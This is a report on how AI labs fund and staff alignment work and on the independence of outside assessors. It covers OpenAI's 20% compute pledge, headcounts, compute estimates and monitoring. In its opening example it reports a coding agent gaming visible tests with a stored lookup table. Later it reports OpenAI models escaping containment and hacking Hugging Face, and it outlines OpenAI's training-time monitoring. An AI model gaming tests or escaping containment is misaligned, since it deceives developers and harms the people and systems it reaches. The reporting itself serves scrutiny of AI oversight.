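# Corporate Investment in AI Alignment and the Independence of Commercial Alignment Tools

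## What is alignment work, and what would independence from the labs mean?

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its developers and users intend, and of checking that it does. Much of the money for it comes from the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the labs). Some also comes from investors in startups that sell alignment tools, often to the labs. Checking alignment raises a question that accountants have long faced with company audits: can outsiders trust a report on a company if its writer is owned by that company or depends on it for money or access?

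### An example of misalignment

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and revise software with little human help. They produce more code than anyone can read, so developers tend to judge the result by automated tests, which run the new program and compare its output with the right answer. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far such tests can mislead. They wrote 30 programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format up to the core of an operating system, and gave each one a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent could see one set and run it repeatedly. The researchers kept the other set hidden. The hidden tests asked for nothing new; they only combined features that the specification already required. The measure is a subtraction:

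Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

A program that does what the specification asks should score about the same on both, which puts Δ near zero.

One task was to write a C compiler, which translates code in the programming language C into instructions a processor can run. OpenAI's agent Codex, running a model that OpenAI has since replaced, wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it put the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the correct outputs in a table 2,900 lines long. Its new "compiler" recognised each test program, looked up the stored output and produced code that printed it. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, so Δ was 97 percentage points. The search software around the agent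 selected versions by their visible score, so it chose the lookup table over the real compiler.

The developer in this story wants a compiler but uses a test score as a proxy, and the agent optimises the score. Researchers call this reward hacking. Lack of skill does not fully explain it, since the agent had already produced a compiler that partly worked. Alignment work includes getting the agent to keep working on the real compiler and detecting when it has not, which here required tests the agent had never seen.

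### Where alignment stops

Three related kinds of work are easy to confuse with alignment. Capability research makes models able to do more. Security protects the system, its data and its infrastructure from theft, tampering and disruption. Content moderation determines what material a service will produce or carry. In principle, the compiler case distinguishes them clearly. An agent that cannot write a compiler has a capability problem, and a thief who copies the model has exploited a security problem. Whether the agent should write a virus on request is a moderation question. An agent that could make progress on the compiler but hands over a lookup table instead is misaligned.

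In practice, alignment work is hard to separate from other work, starting with capability research. Deliberate cheats like the lookup table were rare in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Far more often, the agent built each feature separately and never made the parts work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers do not regard that as deliberate, and it is debatable whether the agent served the tests at the user's expense or was just not good enough. A follow-up experiment helps a little to distinguish the two. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test scores on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents were able to combine features but the original tests had not shown them they needed to. On the compiler task, the same change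 widened the gap by 25 points because the agent struggled with a larger set of conflicting demands. The gap therefore reflects both misplaced effort and lack of ability. Stronger models also showed smaller gaps, though never zero, so a lab could count much of its ordinary capability research as progress on alignment with some justification.

Alignment is also hard to separate from security, reliability and moderation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, treats security as including the prevention of hijacking, where an attacker turns an AI system to harmful ends. But a hijacked agent has also stopped pursuing what its user intends, so hijacking can be seen as an alignment problem too. The paper's category of "unintended system behavior" includes reward hacking as well as plain capability failures and biased outputs.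 Moderation overlaps with alignment because labs train models to refuse requests for weapon recipes with much the same methods they use to train them to follow instructions.

Any figure on alignment spending depends on how alignment is defined. A hypothetical lab might have 100 researchers, of whom 5 study whether models deceive their developers, 25 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and 10 protect the lab's systems from intruders. The lab could defensibly report that 5%, 30% or 40% of its researchers work on alignment or "safety", depending on which groups it counts.

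### Suppliers, assessors and auditors

A provider is any organisation outside the labs that supplies alignment tools or services, for profit or not. The terms for their work are loose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" for a range of arrangements in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. It is more useful to sort the work by who relies on it.

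A supplier provides a method that the lab uses itself, such as software that scans an agent's code for lookup tables. An assessor tests the lab's models or practices and reports the results. It might, for example, write hidden tests and run the agent on them. An auditor verifies the lab's own claims on behalf of people who cannot see the evidence. If a lab announced that its agent cheats on fewer than 1% of tasks, an auditor would want the raw records, proof that the lab tested the same model it sells, and some assurance that nobody left out the bad runs.

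The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the labs' industry body, divides the work along similar lines. Outsiders can supplement a lab's staff with expertise or extra labor, which is close to a supplier's role. They can test a model by methods of their own choosing, as an assessor does. Or they can confirm the lab's work by re-running its tests and checking whether its conclusions follow. Confirmation closely resembles auditing, but a lab can commission a confirmation for its own use, while an audit in the sense used here has to report its findings to outsiders. The Forum leaves broader auditing practices outside the report's scope.

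Independence matters little for a supplier because the lab can test whether the method works. For example, a lab that buys a scanner for detecting lookup tables can plant fifty of them among genuine programs and count how many the scanner catches. A supplier that depends on one lab for its revenue may oversell, but the lab can notice and usually has a reason to check. Independence matters more when the lab cites the scanner to the public as evidence that its agents are safe, because an auditor then has to vouch for the scanner to people who cannot test it.

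An auditor sells a statement that its readers cannot check because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. If readers suspect that the lab could have softened the conclusion, the audit is worth very little to them, however careful the work was. Assessors fall between suppliers and auditors. A test report that stays inside the lab works like a supplier's product, but one that is quoted at a product launch has to be as credible as an audit.

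Many organisations hold more than one role. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also offers Docent, a product for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Apollo Research advertises a product called Watcher, and announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it would assess models from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Transluce, Apollo Research, the evaluator METR and the tool maker Goodfire as embedded assessors, meaning assessors whose staff work inside a lab with access to non-public models and records.

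Accountants call one danger of such mixtures self-review. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, the International Federation of Accountants' primer on the profession's ethics code, gives the example of an audit firm whose advisory group had earlier consulted on the plans under audit. A provider that sold a lab a cheating detector would be in the same position if it later certified that the lab's agents do not cheat.

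### The five ties

A provider can depend on a lab in five ways.

- Ownership: the lab holds shares in the provider, or the provider or its people hold shares in the lab. Example: an assessor's director still owns stock from an old job at the lab she is testing.
- Revenue: the lab, or people whose wealth comes from it, pay the provider's bills. Example: a startup earns half its income from one lab's contract.
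- Access: the provider needs models, records or computing capacity that only the lab can open. Example: a lab declines to invite an assessor back after a harsh report.
- Publication rights: the lab has a say in what the provider may publish, and when. Example: a contract lets the lab strike out passages before release.
- Staff: people move between the two, or hope to. Example: an evaluator is negotiating for a job at the lab whose model he is evaluating.

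A list of clients may not show an organisation's revenue ties to the labs. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports no revenue from AI developers as organisations in 2025, but it also reports that 6% of that year's revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often begin to worry about an auditor's independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. The comparison is loose, because a donor is not a client and donors who share an employer need not act together. Still, 38% is a large share to come from the staff of two companies that Transluce might evaluate.

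An assessor can turn down a lab's money and shares, but without access it can test only what the public can test. Apollo Research's pilot puts six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Any further stay would need OpenAI's consent. Brundage and colleagues warn that even when an auditor's pay does not depend on results, the auditor may believe that future work or continued access does. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the critic Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the same complaint about AEF-1, a written standard for independent evaluations, and adds that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers.

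OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right is useful even if some findings stay confidential, because readers can learn what Apollo could not examine.

Staff ties to the labs are common in such a small field. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises several organisations for their closeness to the industry, including Guidelight, and cites the fact that Page Hedley, who runs it, was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. A past job at a lab is weak evidence of bias, and many people learned how these models work at the labs. A pending job offer seems more worrying because the lab can still withdraw it.

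People at labs and evaluation organisations already accept much of this list. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations, goes further. It calls for no lab ownership or control of evaluators, no other significant business between the two, and no payment that depends on findings. It also calls for access equal to that of a lab's highly privileged employees, and for limits on what a lab may redact and for how long. It has no separate condition on the movement of staff, which falls under a general demand to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

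### Independence in fact and verifiable independence

A provider is independent in fact if its findings would be the same whatever the lab wanted them to be. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what the provider would have written under other circumstances. Independence is verifiable when outsiders can inspect the provider's ties to the lab and judge whether any of them could have biased the findings.

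IFAC makes a similar distinction for financial auditors between independence of mind, meaning freedom from influence, and independence in appearance, which depends on how a "reasonable and informed third party" would see the auditor. Auditors must have both. The profession accepts no safeguard for some ties. For example, an auditor may not have a financial interest in an audit client, however honest the auditor is. Verifiable independence requires somewhat more than a good appearance, because an assessor can look independent by withholding information. Outsiders would need to know who owns the provider, what share of its income comes from each lab, what the contract allows the lab to remove, and where the staff worked before.

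An assessor can have either kind of independence without the other. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators generally negotiate individual contracts under strict confidentiality, sometimes without even disclosing who the evaluator is. Outsiders can't tell a scrupulous assessor under such a contract from a captured one. An assessor can also disclose every payment and shareholding and still soften part of a report because of a conversation about a job.

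Readers can partly check Transluce's independence. It publishes its revenue shares, promises to disclose paid evaluations and donated computing credits, and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Readers still have to take its word that people with such interests were kept out of those evaluations.

### How venture funding works

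The ownership of a for-profit provider can change a good deal over time, because startups commonly fund their early work by selling shares in rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on). The share price in each round sets the company's valuation. Investors who pay $20 million for 20% of a company value it at $100 million, including the money they put in. If new investors later pay $100 million for 25%, the valuation becomes $400 million and the earlier investors' stake shrinks to 15%, worth $60 million on paper. To get cash for their shares, investors usually need an exit, in which another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange. Venture funds typically promise to return money to their own backers within about ten years, so they want an exit in that time, and they often hold a board seat that lets them press for one. A corporate venture arm, the part of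 an operating company that buys stakes in startups, may also want an early look at a technology or a good position from which to buy the whole startup. The possible buyers of a company that sells alignment tools include the labs whose models those tools inspect. Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce have no shares to sell and therefore no exit of this kind.

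## What became of OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to put a fifth of the computing power it had then secured into aligning AI systems much smarter than people. This is probably the best-known pledge any company has made to alignment. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping it, because the company left important terms open and they can't see how it uses its processors.

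### The announcement

The pledge came with a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. At the time, labs aligned their models largely by having people rate the models' answers and training on the ratings. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that this method depends on people's ability to supervise the system, and that people could not reliably supervise a system much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, test it hard, and then use large amounts of compute (processing capacity for training, studying and running models) to align more capable systems step by step. The tests would include deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's methods detected them. OpenAI set itself a four-year deadline, which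 Leike took to mean mid-2027 in an interview with Filan (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. It first wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged the same share "over the next four years" to a research problem it called "superintelligence alignment".

In both versions, the promise covers a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it might buy later. In the second, the compute is for a research problem and does not all have to go to one team, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. Leike confirmed both points in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that the base was everything OpenAI had access to plus everything it had ordered, and that a different team that was good at running methods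 at scale might end up using much of the promised fifth. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. It did not explain in the announcement how it would spread the compute over the four years.

Many people thought OpenAI had promised more than it had. Wiblin introduced the interview by telling listeners that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", so its sentence could be read as including all the computing power OpenAI would acquire by 2027.

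### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation the same week, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI moved the researchers into its broader research arm.

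Days later, half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised compute. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and Superalignment's regular allocation was far below 20%. Teams could also ask for "flex" compute between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

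Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources all agreed that there was a shortfall but disagreed about its cause. Five said that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the start.

A shortfall at one team doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because other teams could in principle have been spending compute on the same problem. But OpenAI had called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet", so it is hard to see why managers would refuse the team's requests if they were trying to keep the promise.

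### A new description of the pledge

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices. They asked what steps the company would take to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if it did not intend to do so, what percentage it was dedicating. Senator Schatz's office published the letter.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was keeping its promise, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported as 20% of its computing resources for safety-related research "over multiple years". Kwon said the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, not to one team. In a social media post that NDTV reproduced, Altman likewise described a commitment to allocate "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

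Kwon had a point about the single team, but the change from "superintelligence alignment" to "safety" was much larger. Stopping ChatGPT from giving out weapon recipes counts as safety, but the 2023 announcement had listed the safety of current models separately, as something OpenAI was already working on. The new description therefore let the company count compute that the original had left out. It also replaced a four-year period with an indefinite one. Altman's post no longer said that the fifth was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so readers could think OpenAI had promised more than it had.

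Kwon replied that OpenAI was upholding the pledge but did not say how much computing power it had used so far, so the senators had no way to check his answer.

### How much compute was it?

The size of the pledge depends on how OpenAI spreads it over time and how fast the company grows. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

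C is OpenAI's capacity in July 2023, and the table assumes that capacity triples once a year and stays constant in between. On the narrowest interpretation, OpenAI owes alignment a total equal to one year's use of 20% of C, and delivers a quarter of that in each of four years. On a more generous one, it sets aside 20% of C for alignment for all four years. The last column shows what many people thought OpenAI had promised.

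| Year of the pledge | Capacity | 20% of C, spread evenly over four years | 20% of C, held throughout | A fifth of each year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to June 2024 | C | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 3C | 1.7% | 6.7% | 20% |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 9C | 0.6% | 2.2% | 20% |
| July 2026 to June 2027 | 27C | 0.2% | 0.7% | 20% |
| All four years | 40C | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |

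Over the whole period, a fifth of each year's capacity is 40 times as much compute as the narrowest interpretation of the promise requires, and 10 times as much as the more generous one does. If OpenAI left everything to the last year, it could meet the narrowest interpretation by using all its processors for alignment for less than three days.

The tripling is an assumption, though a reasonable one. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), gives the company's capacity in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* as 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, treats the first two as year-end figures in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so neither gives the value of C in July 2023. For 2026, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned spending on compute at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025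 budget, though spending is only a rough guide to capacity.

Other assumptions would raise or lower these figures. Newer chips do more work per watt, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its electrical capacity tripled. With fourfold growth, the fourth-year shares fall to about 0.1% and 0.3%. Leike's definition of the base included processors on order, which would raise the shares. If those orders matched what OpenAI was already running, the shares in both "20% of C" columns would double.

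The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team actually received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to four people close to its work. The blogger thezvi relays the figure in *OpenAI #16*. The team existed only in the pledge's first year. It would have received 5% that year if OpenAI had spread the promised fifth evenly over the pledge's term, or 20% if OpenAI had given it a constant fifth. It therefore received at most two fifths of the smaller amount, and possibly as little as a twentieth of the larger one.

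The team was refused compute it believed it could use, which counts against the explanation that OpenAI was waiting until the team was ready for it. There is still a reasonable argument for starting slowly. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that no existing alignment method was really ready to run at scale, and a team with nothing to scale up would waste a fifth of a lab's processors. On that view, the lab should provide the compute late, once an automated researcher exists to use it.

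Leike also answered the complaint that a fixed amount would shrink relative to OpenAI's growing total. He thought it better to compare the pledge with earlier spending on alignment, and said the increase was well over threefold. That comparison is a fair measure of how generous the pledge was in 2023, but a worse measure of whether alignment research can keep up with the models, since OpenAI uses the compute it adds each year to build more capable ones.

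The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to meet the literal pledge, which on the narrowest interpretation would require little computing power. But the accounts of the team's resources leave little doubt that the team got less than the announcement had led its members and the public to expect.

### Reorganising safety again

When OpenAI ended Superalignment, it moved alignment researchers closer to the people who build its models. It made a similar change in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research organisations. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, left as the merger took place. Safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety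 organisation under a research lead.

One argument for such mergers is that many alignment techniques work by changing how a model trains, so the people who develop them need access to training runs and influence over them. Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman made roughly this argument after Leike resigned, when they called for a "very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". But alignment may lose a leader who can fight for its budget. Kahn's sources thought that only Sutskever had enough standing inside OpenAI to win compute for Superalignment. A merger also makes a compute pledge harder to check, because a single research group can run the same experiment to make a model both more useful and better behaved.

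A dispute over another OpenAI team shows how little outsiders can learn from an organisation chart. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial that the team had been disbanded. OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper had also written that senior staff in existing teams now handled the separate risks. The two sides agreed on much of the arrangement but disagreed about whether it was still a team. Neither account shows whether the people involved had more or less compute and authority than before.

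### The 2026 pauses

By then OpenAI had a more immediate reason to spend on safety. In July 2026 its models escaped from a test onto the public internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one. Separately, OpenAI disclosed on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy.

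On August 18 OpenAI revealed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the largest planned run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Its policy had committed it to pause at the critical level.

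Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. In remarks that thezvi quotes, Altman told Heath that "a lot of compute" had gone to alignment research and new monitoring systems. Altman didn't say how much, and we can't infer the amount from the pause in training, because the freed processors could have gone to other work.

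Despite the first set of fixes, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20 through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training again, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

The pauses are evidence that OpenAI will give up some speed for safety. They also suggest that a lab reallocates compute more readily in response to an immediate threat than to keep a public pledge. Superalignment's researchers had been publicly promised computing power but, by their account, could not get the processors. Two years later, an attack on another company and a dangerous new capability led to a shift within weeks. One commentator whom thezvi quotes saw the August pause as self-interest,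 because a company has little use for models that hack out of its systems and expose it to lawsuits. That motive is useful, but it gives a company more reason to work on problems that already harm it than to prepare for systems that do not yet exist, which was Superalignment's task.

### Why the new 20% is not the old one

OpenAI's August announcement included another 20% figure and described an expanded system for monitoring its models during training and testing. Small classifiers check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of break-ins, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within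 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models use to produce the output being monitored. An OpenAI employee joked online, "superalignment achieved", alluding to the company's earlier promise of a fifth of its computing power.

The two figures match by coincidence. The pledge was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the monitoring figure is a share of the compute used for certain work in 2026. The monitoring system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. If that work took up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would require about 2% more. Even if OpenAI used all its compute for inference and the monitoring of it, monitoring would take up a sixth of the total (20 parts out of 120).

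In absolute terms, though, monitoring could easily use more compute than the pledge required. With capacity tripling each year, 20% of C is only 0.7% of the total in the pledge's fourth year, and monitoring would use more than that once it covered over about 4% of OpenAI's compute. So OpenAI may well be devoting enough compute, and the better objection is to how it uses that compute. Monitoring is alignment work in the broad sense, because it checks whether models are doing what OpenAI intends, and it has something in common with Superalignment's plan to use AI systems to evaluate other AI systems. But most of the compute goes to running a detector on current models, and the amount rises with the activity to watch, whether or not anyone learns how to align a smarter system. The 2023 pledge was for research into that problem, but under the description Kwon and Altman gave in 2024, OpenAI could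 plausibly count all of its monitoring.

### What a checkable pledge would specify

To let outsiders check such a pledge, a company would need to define the total computing power the share is taken from, the period it covers and the work that counts towards it, and name someone to verify the result.

A lab that promises a share of its computing power needs to specify when the total is measured and in what unit. It can promise a share of what it owns today or of whatever it owns each year, and the table above shows how much the two soon differ. The unit matters because some chips do more computation than others for the same electricity. If a lab left its alignment team on old processors, the team's share of electricity could stay constant while its share of useful computation fell. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its estimates by converting each type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia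 H100 processors, based on how many operations it can perform.

A quarterly minimum would suit a company that already budgets compute by the quarter. The minimum could start low and rise, which would answer Leike's worry that the methods were not ready. A single total due after four years lets a lab put off providing nearly all of the compute, and nobody can say it has broken its promise until the four years are over.

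The hardest part of a computing quota to define is which work counts toward it. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Overlap like this also makes any figure on alignment spending uncertain. It would help more to report separate figures for research on aligning future systems, alignment training of current products, and monitoring than to report one total. Readers who disagreed about what counts could then add up the figures they cared about. A quota would still measure only effort, and a lab could meet it with large, pointless experiments.

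A workable pledge might commit a lab to use at least 10% of its compute, measured in H100 equivalents, on a published list of alignment research topics in every quarter until the end of 2028. An outside auditor could compare the lab's figure with records of which team ran which job on which chips, and inspect a sample of jobs to check that they were labeled accurately. The lab could keep its total capacity secret by publishing only the percentage. The auditor would need the right to publish a figure below 10% without the lab's approval, and enough other income to risk losing the contract by doing so.

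## How much staff and research do the large developers give to alignment?

No large developer appears to publish the share of its staff, research or compute that goes to alignment. Outsiders have tried to estimate it by counting people, publications and chips. Most of these counts measure "safety" work, which is usually broader than alignment, and none covers every company.

### Counting people

The best available headcount comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a site that curates articles, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4%. Olson wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in their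 jobs, by a "rough estimate", looked like a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

Mentat also gives figures of about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which would leave roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. This is surprising, since *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Perhaps OpenAI does more than its reputation suggests, or perhaps the count used a wider definition for OpenAI than for the others. Nobody can tell, because, as Mentat points out, the column does not define a safety role, which could mean alignment research, policy, trust and safety (dealing with abuse of a product) or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults).

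Older figures for OpenAI show how much the definition matters. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. That August, a former researcher said that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The difference between Superalignment's 25 people and the 200 counted in March 2026 may not mean that OpenAI's safety staff grew eightfold, because Superalignment worked on future systems and the later count may well include people who protect users of current products. The total could rise even if OpenAI lost half of the first group, as long as it hired enough people for the second.

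Total headcount is also a poor base for the share. If a lab with 100 safety researchers among 3,000 employees hires 2,000 engineers and salespeople, its safety share falls from 3.3% to 2%, though nobody has stopped doing safety research. Something like this may be happening now. Nolan puts Anthropic's staff at more than 5,000 in November 2026, and Mentat cites a report from March that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount during the year. A falling share can still matter inside a company. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

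The xAI figure of two or three safety staff may already be out of date. More than 50 researchers and engineers working on the company's Grok models have left since SpaceX bought it in February 2026, according to Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. Olson's count leaves out Meta and Microsoft, and neither appears to publish its own figure.

Headcounts also leave out the work that AI systems do. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people who find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. The test covered only its safeguards against biological weapons, which concern misuse more than alignment. But if software can match hundreds of outside testers,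 the number of people on a safety team is a poor guide to how much work it does. The same is true of the teams that make models more capable, so automation does not necessarily favour safety.

### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a study published in January, looked at what three labs publish. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. All three sets ended in 2025. Google's language model Gemini read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each company. The curve estimates, for any date, how likely a new publication was to be about safety. (Technically, it is a piecewise-linear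 spline regression with a binomial response.)

Rounding can distort the result. If Gemini gave each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, roughly four should be, but the study would count none. Titles can also mislead. Anthropic's alignment team features *The persona selection model* on its web page, *Alignment*, but few readers would guess from the title that it is alignment research.

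The study found that Anthropic's safety share clearly fell over time, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. It plots these shares as curves without giving percentages. It concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally.

That ranking is less reliable than the trends, largely for reasons given in the study. Google DeepMind's share is based on an index of papers, while the other two are based on posts on company websites, so it is not comparable with them. According to the study, Google DeepMind's share probably reflects researchers' time better than the others do, and OpenAI is probably more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. The study also counts every publication equally, whether the work took a week or a year.

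Even the trend within one company may reflect a change in what it chooses to post. The study suggests that Anthropic's product teams, such as the one behind its coding agent Claude Code, may have started posting more. Anthropic's alignment team also has a separate blog, and a count of posts on the main site misses anything published only there. If the team moved more of its work to that blog over the years, the safety share on the main site would fall even if the team were publishing more overall.

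Secrecy probably biases the figures in the other direction, because labs have good commercial reasons to hide better ways of training frontier models and usually lose less by publishing safety results. Safety may therefore make up a larger share of a lab's publications than of its research. The bias is probably smaller at Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of applied work that reveals little about its best language models. Safety could therefore make up a smaller share of its publications than of OpenAI's, even if the two labs divided their language-model research in the same way.

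The study left out Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Its stated reasons for excluding other companies were that they lacked a convenient collection of their publications and seemed less important.

### Counting chips

Compute would be a useful measure, because even a well-staffed team makes little progress if it can't run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It puts Anthropic at more than a million, though that estimate rests largely on an OpenAI memo to investors about its rival's data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI.

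Google and Meta are harder to estimate because their AI labs share chips with the rest of the company. Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers, and both companies use chips to recommend content. Google had four or five million H100 equivalents in total, depending on how quickly new chips come into service, and Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of them. Meta owned about 2.3 million, and its frontier lab probably had access to considerably fewer. Epoch AI says it does not know much about the scale of Microsoft's own frontier work.

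All these estimates combine research, training and running models for customers. They do not separate out safety, so its share cannot be calculated from them. But even a small share can be a large amount of compute. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,400 H100 equivalents, roughly a sixth of all the compute it had used two years earlier.

As with OpenAI's pledge, any share of compute a lab reported for alignment would depend on which total it used. According to Epoch AI, most of Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 went to research and training. If that share was 60%, an alignment team that used 3% of all Anthropic's compute would be using 5% of the company's research and training compute, and Anthropic could truthfully quote either number. No lab appears to report such a share. OpenAI has come closest, with its 2023 pledge and its estimate of what monitoring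 costs, but neither shows how much compute alignment researchers get.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026, Anthropic made the disclosures required before a company sells shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also describes a trust, meant to be independent and financially disinterested, that will generally choose a majority of the board. These arrangements could affect how much Anthropic spends on safety, but they do not set an amount.

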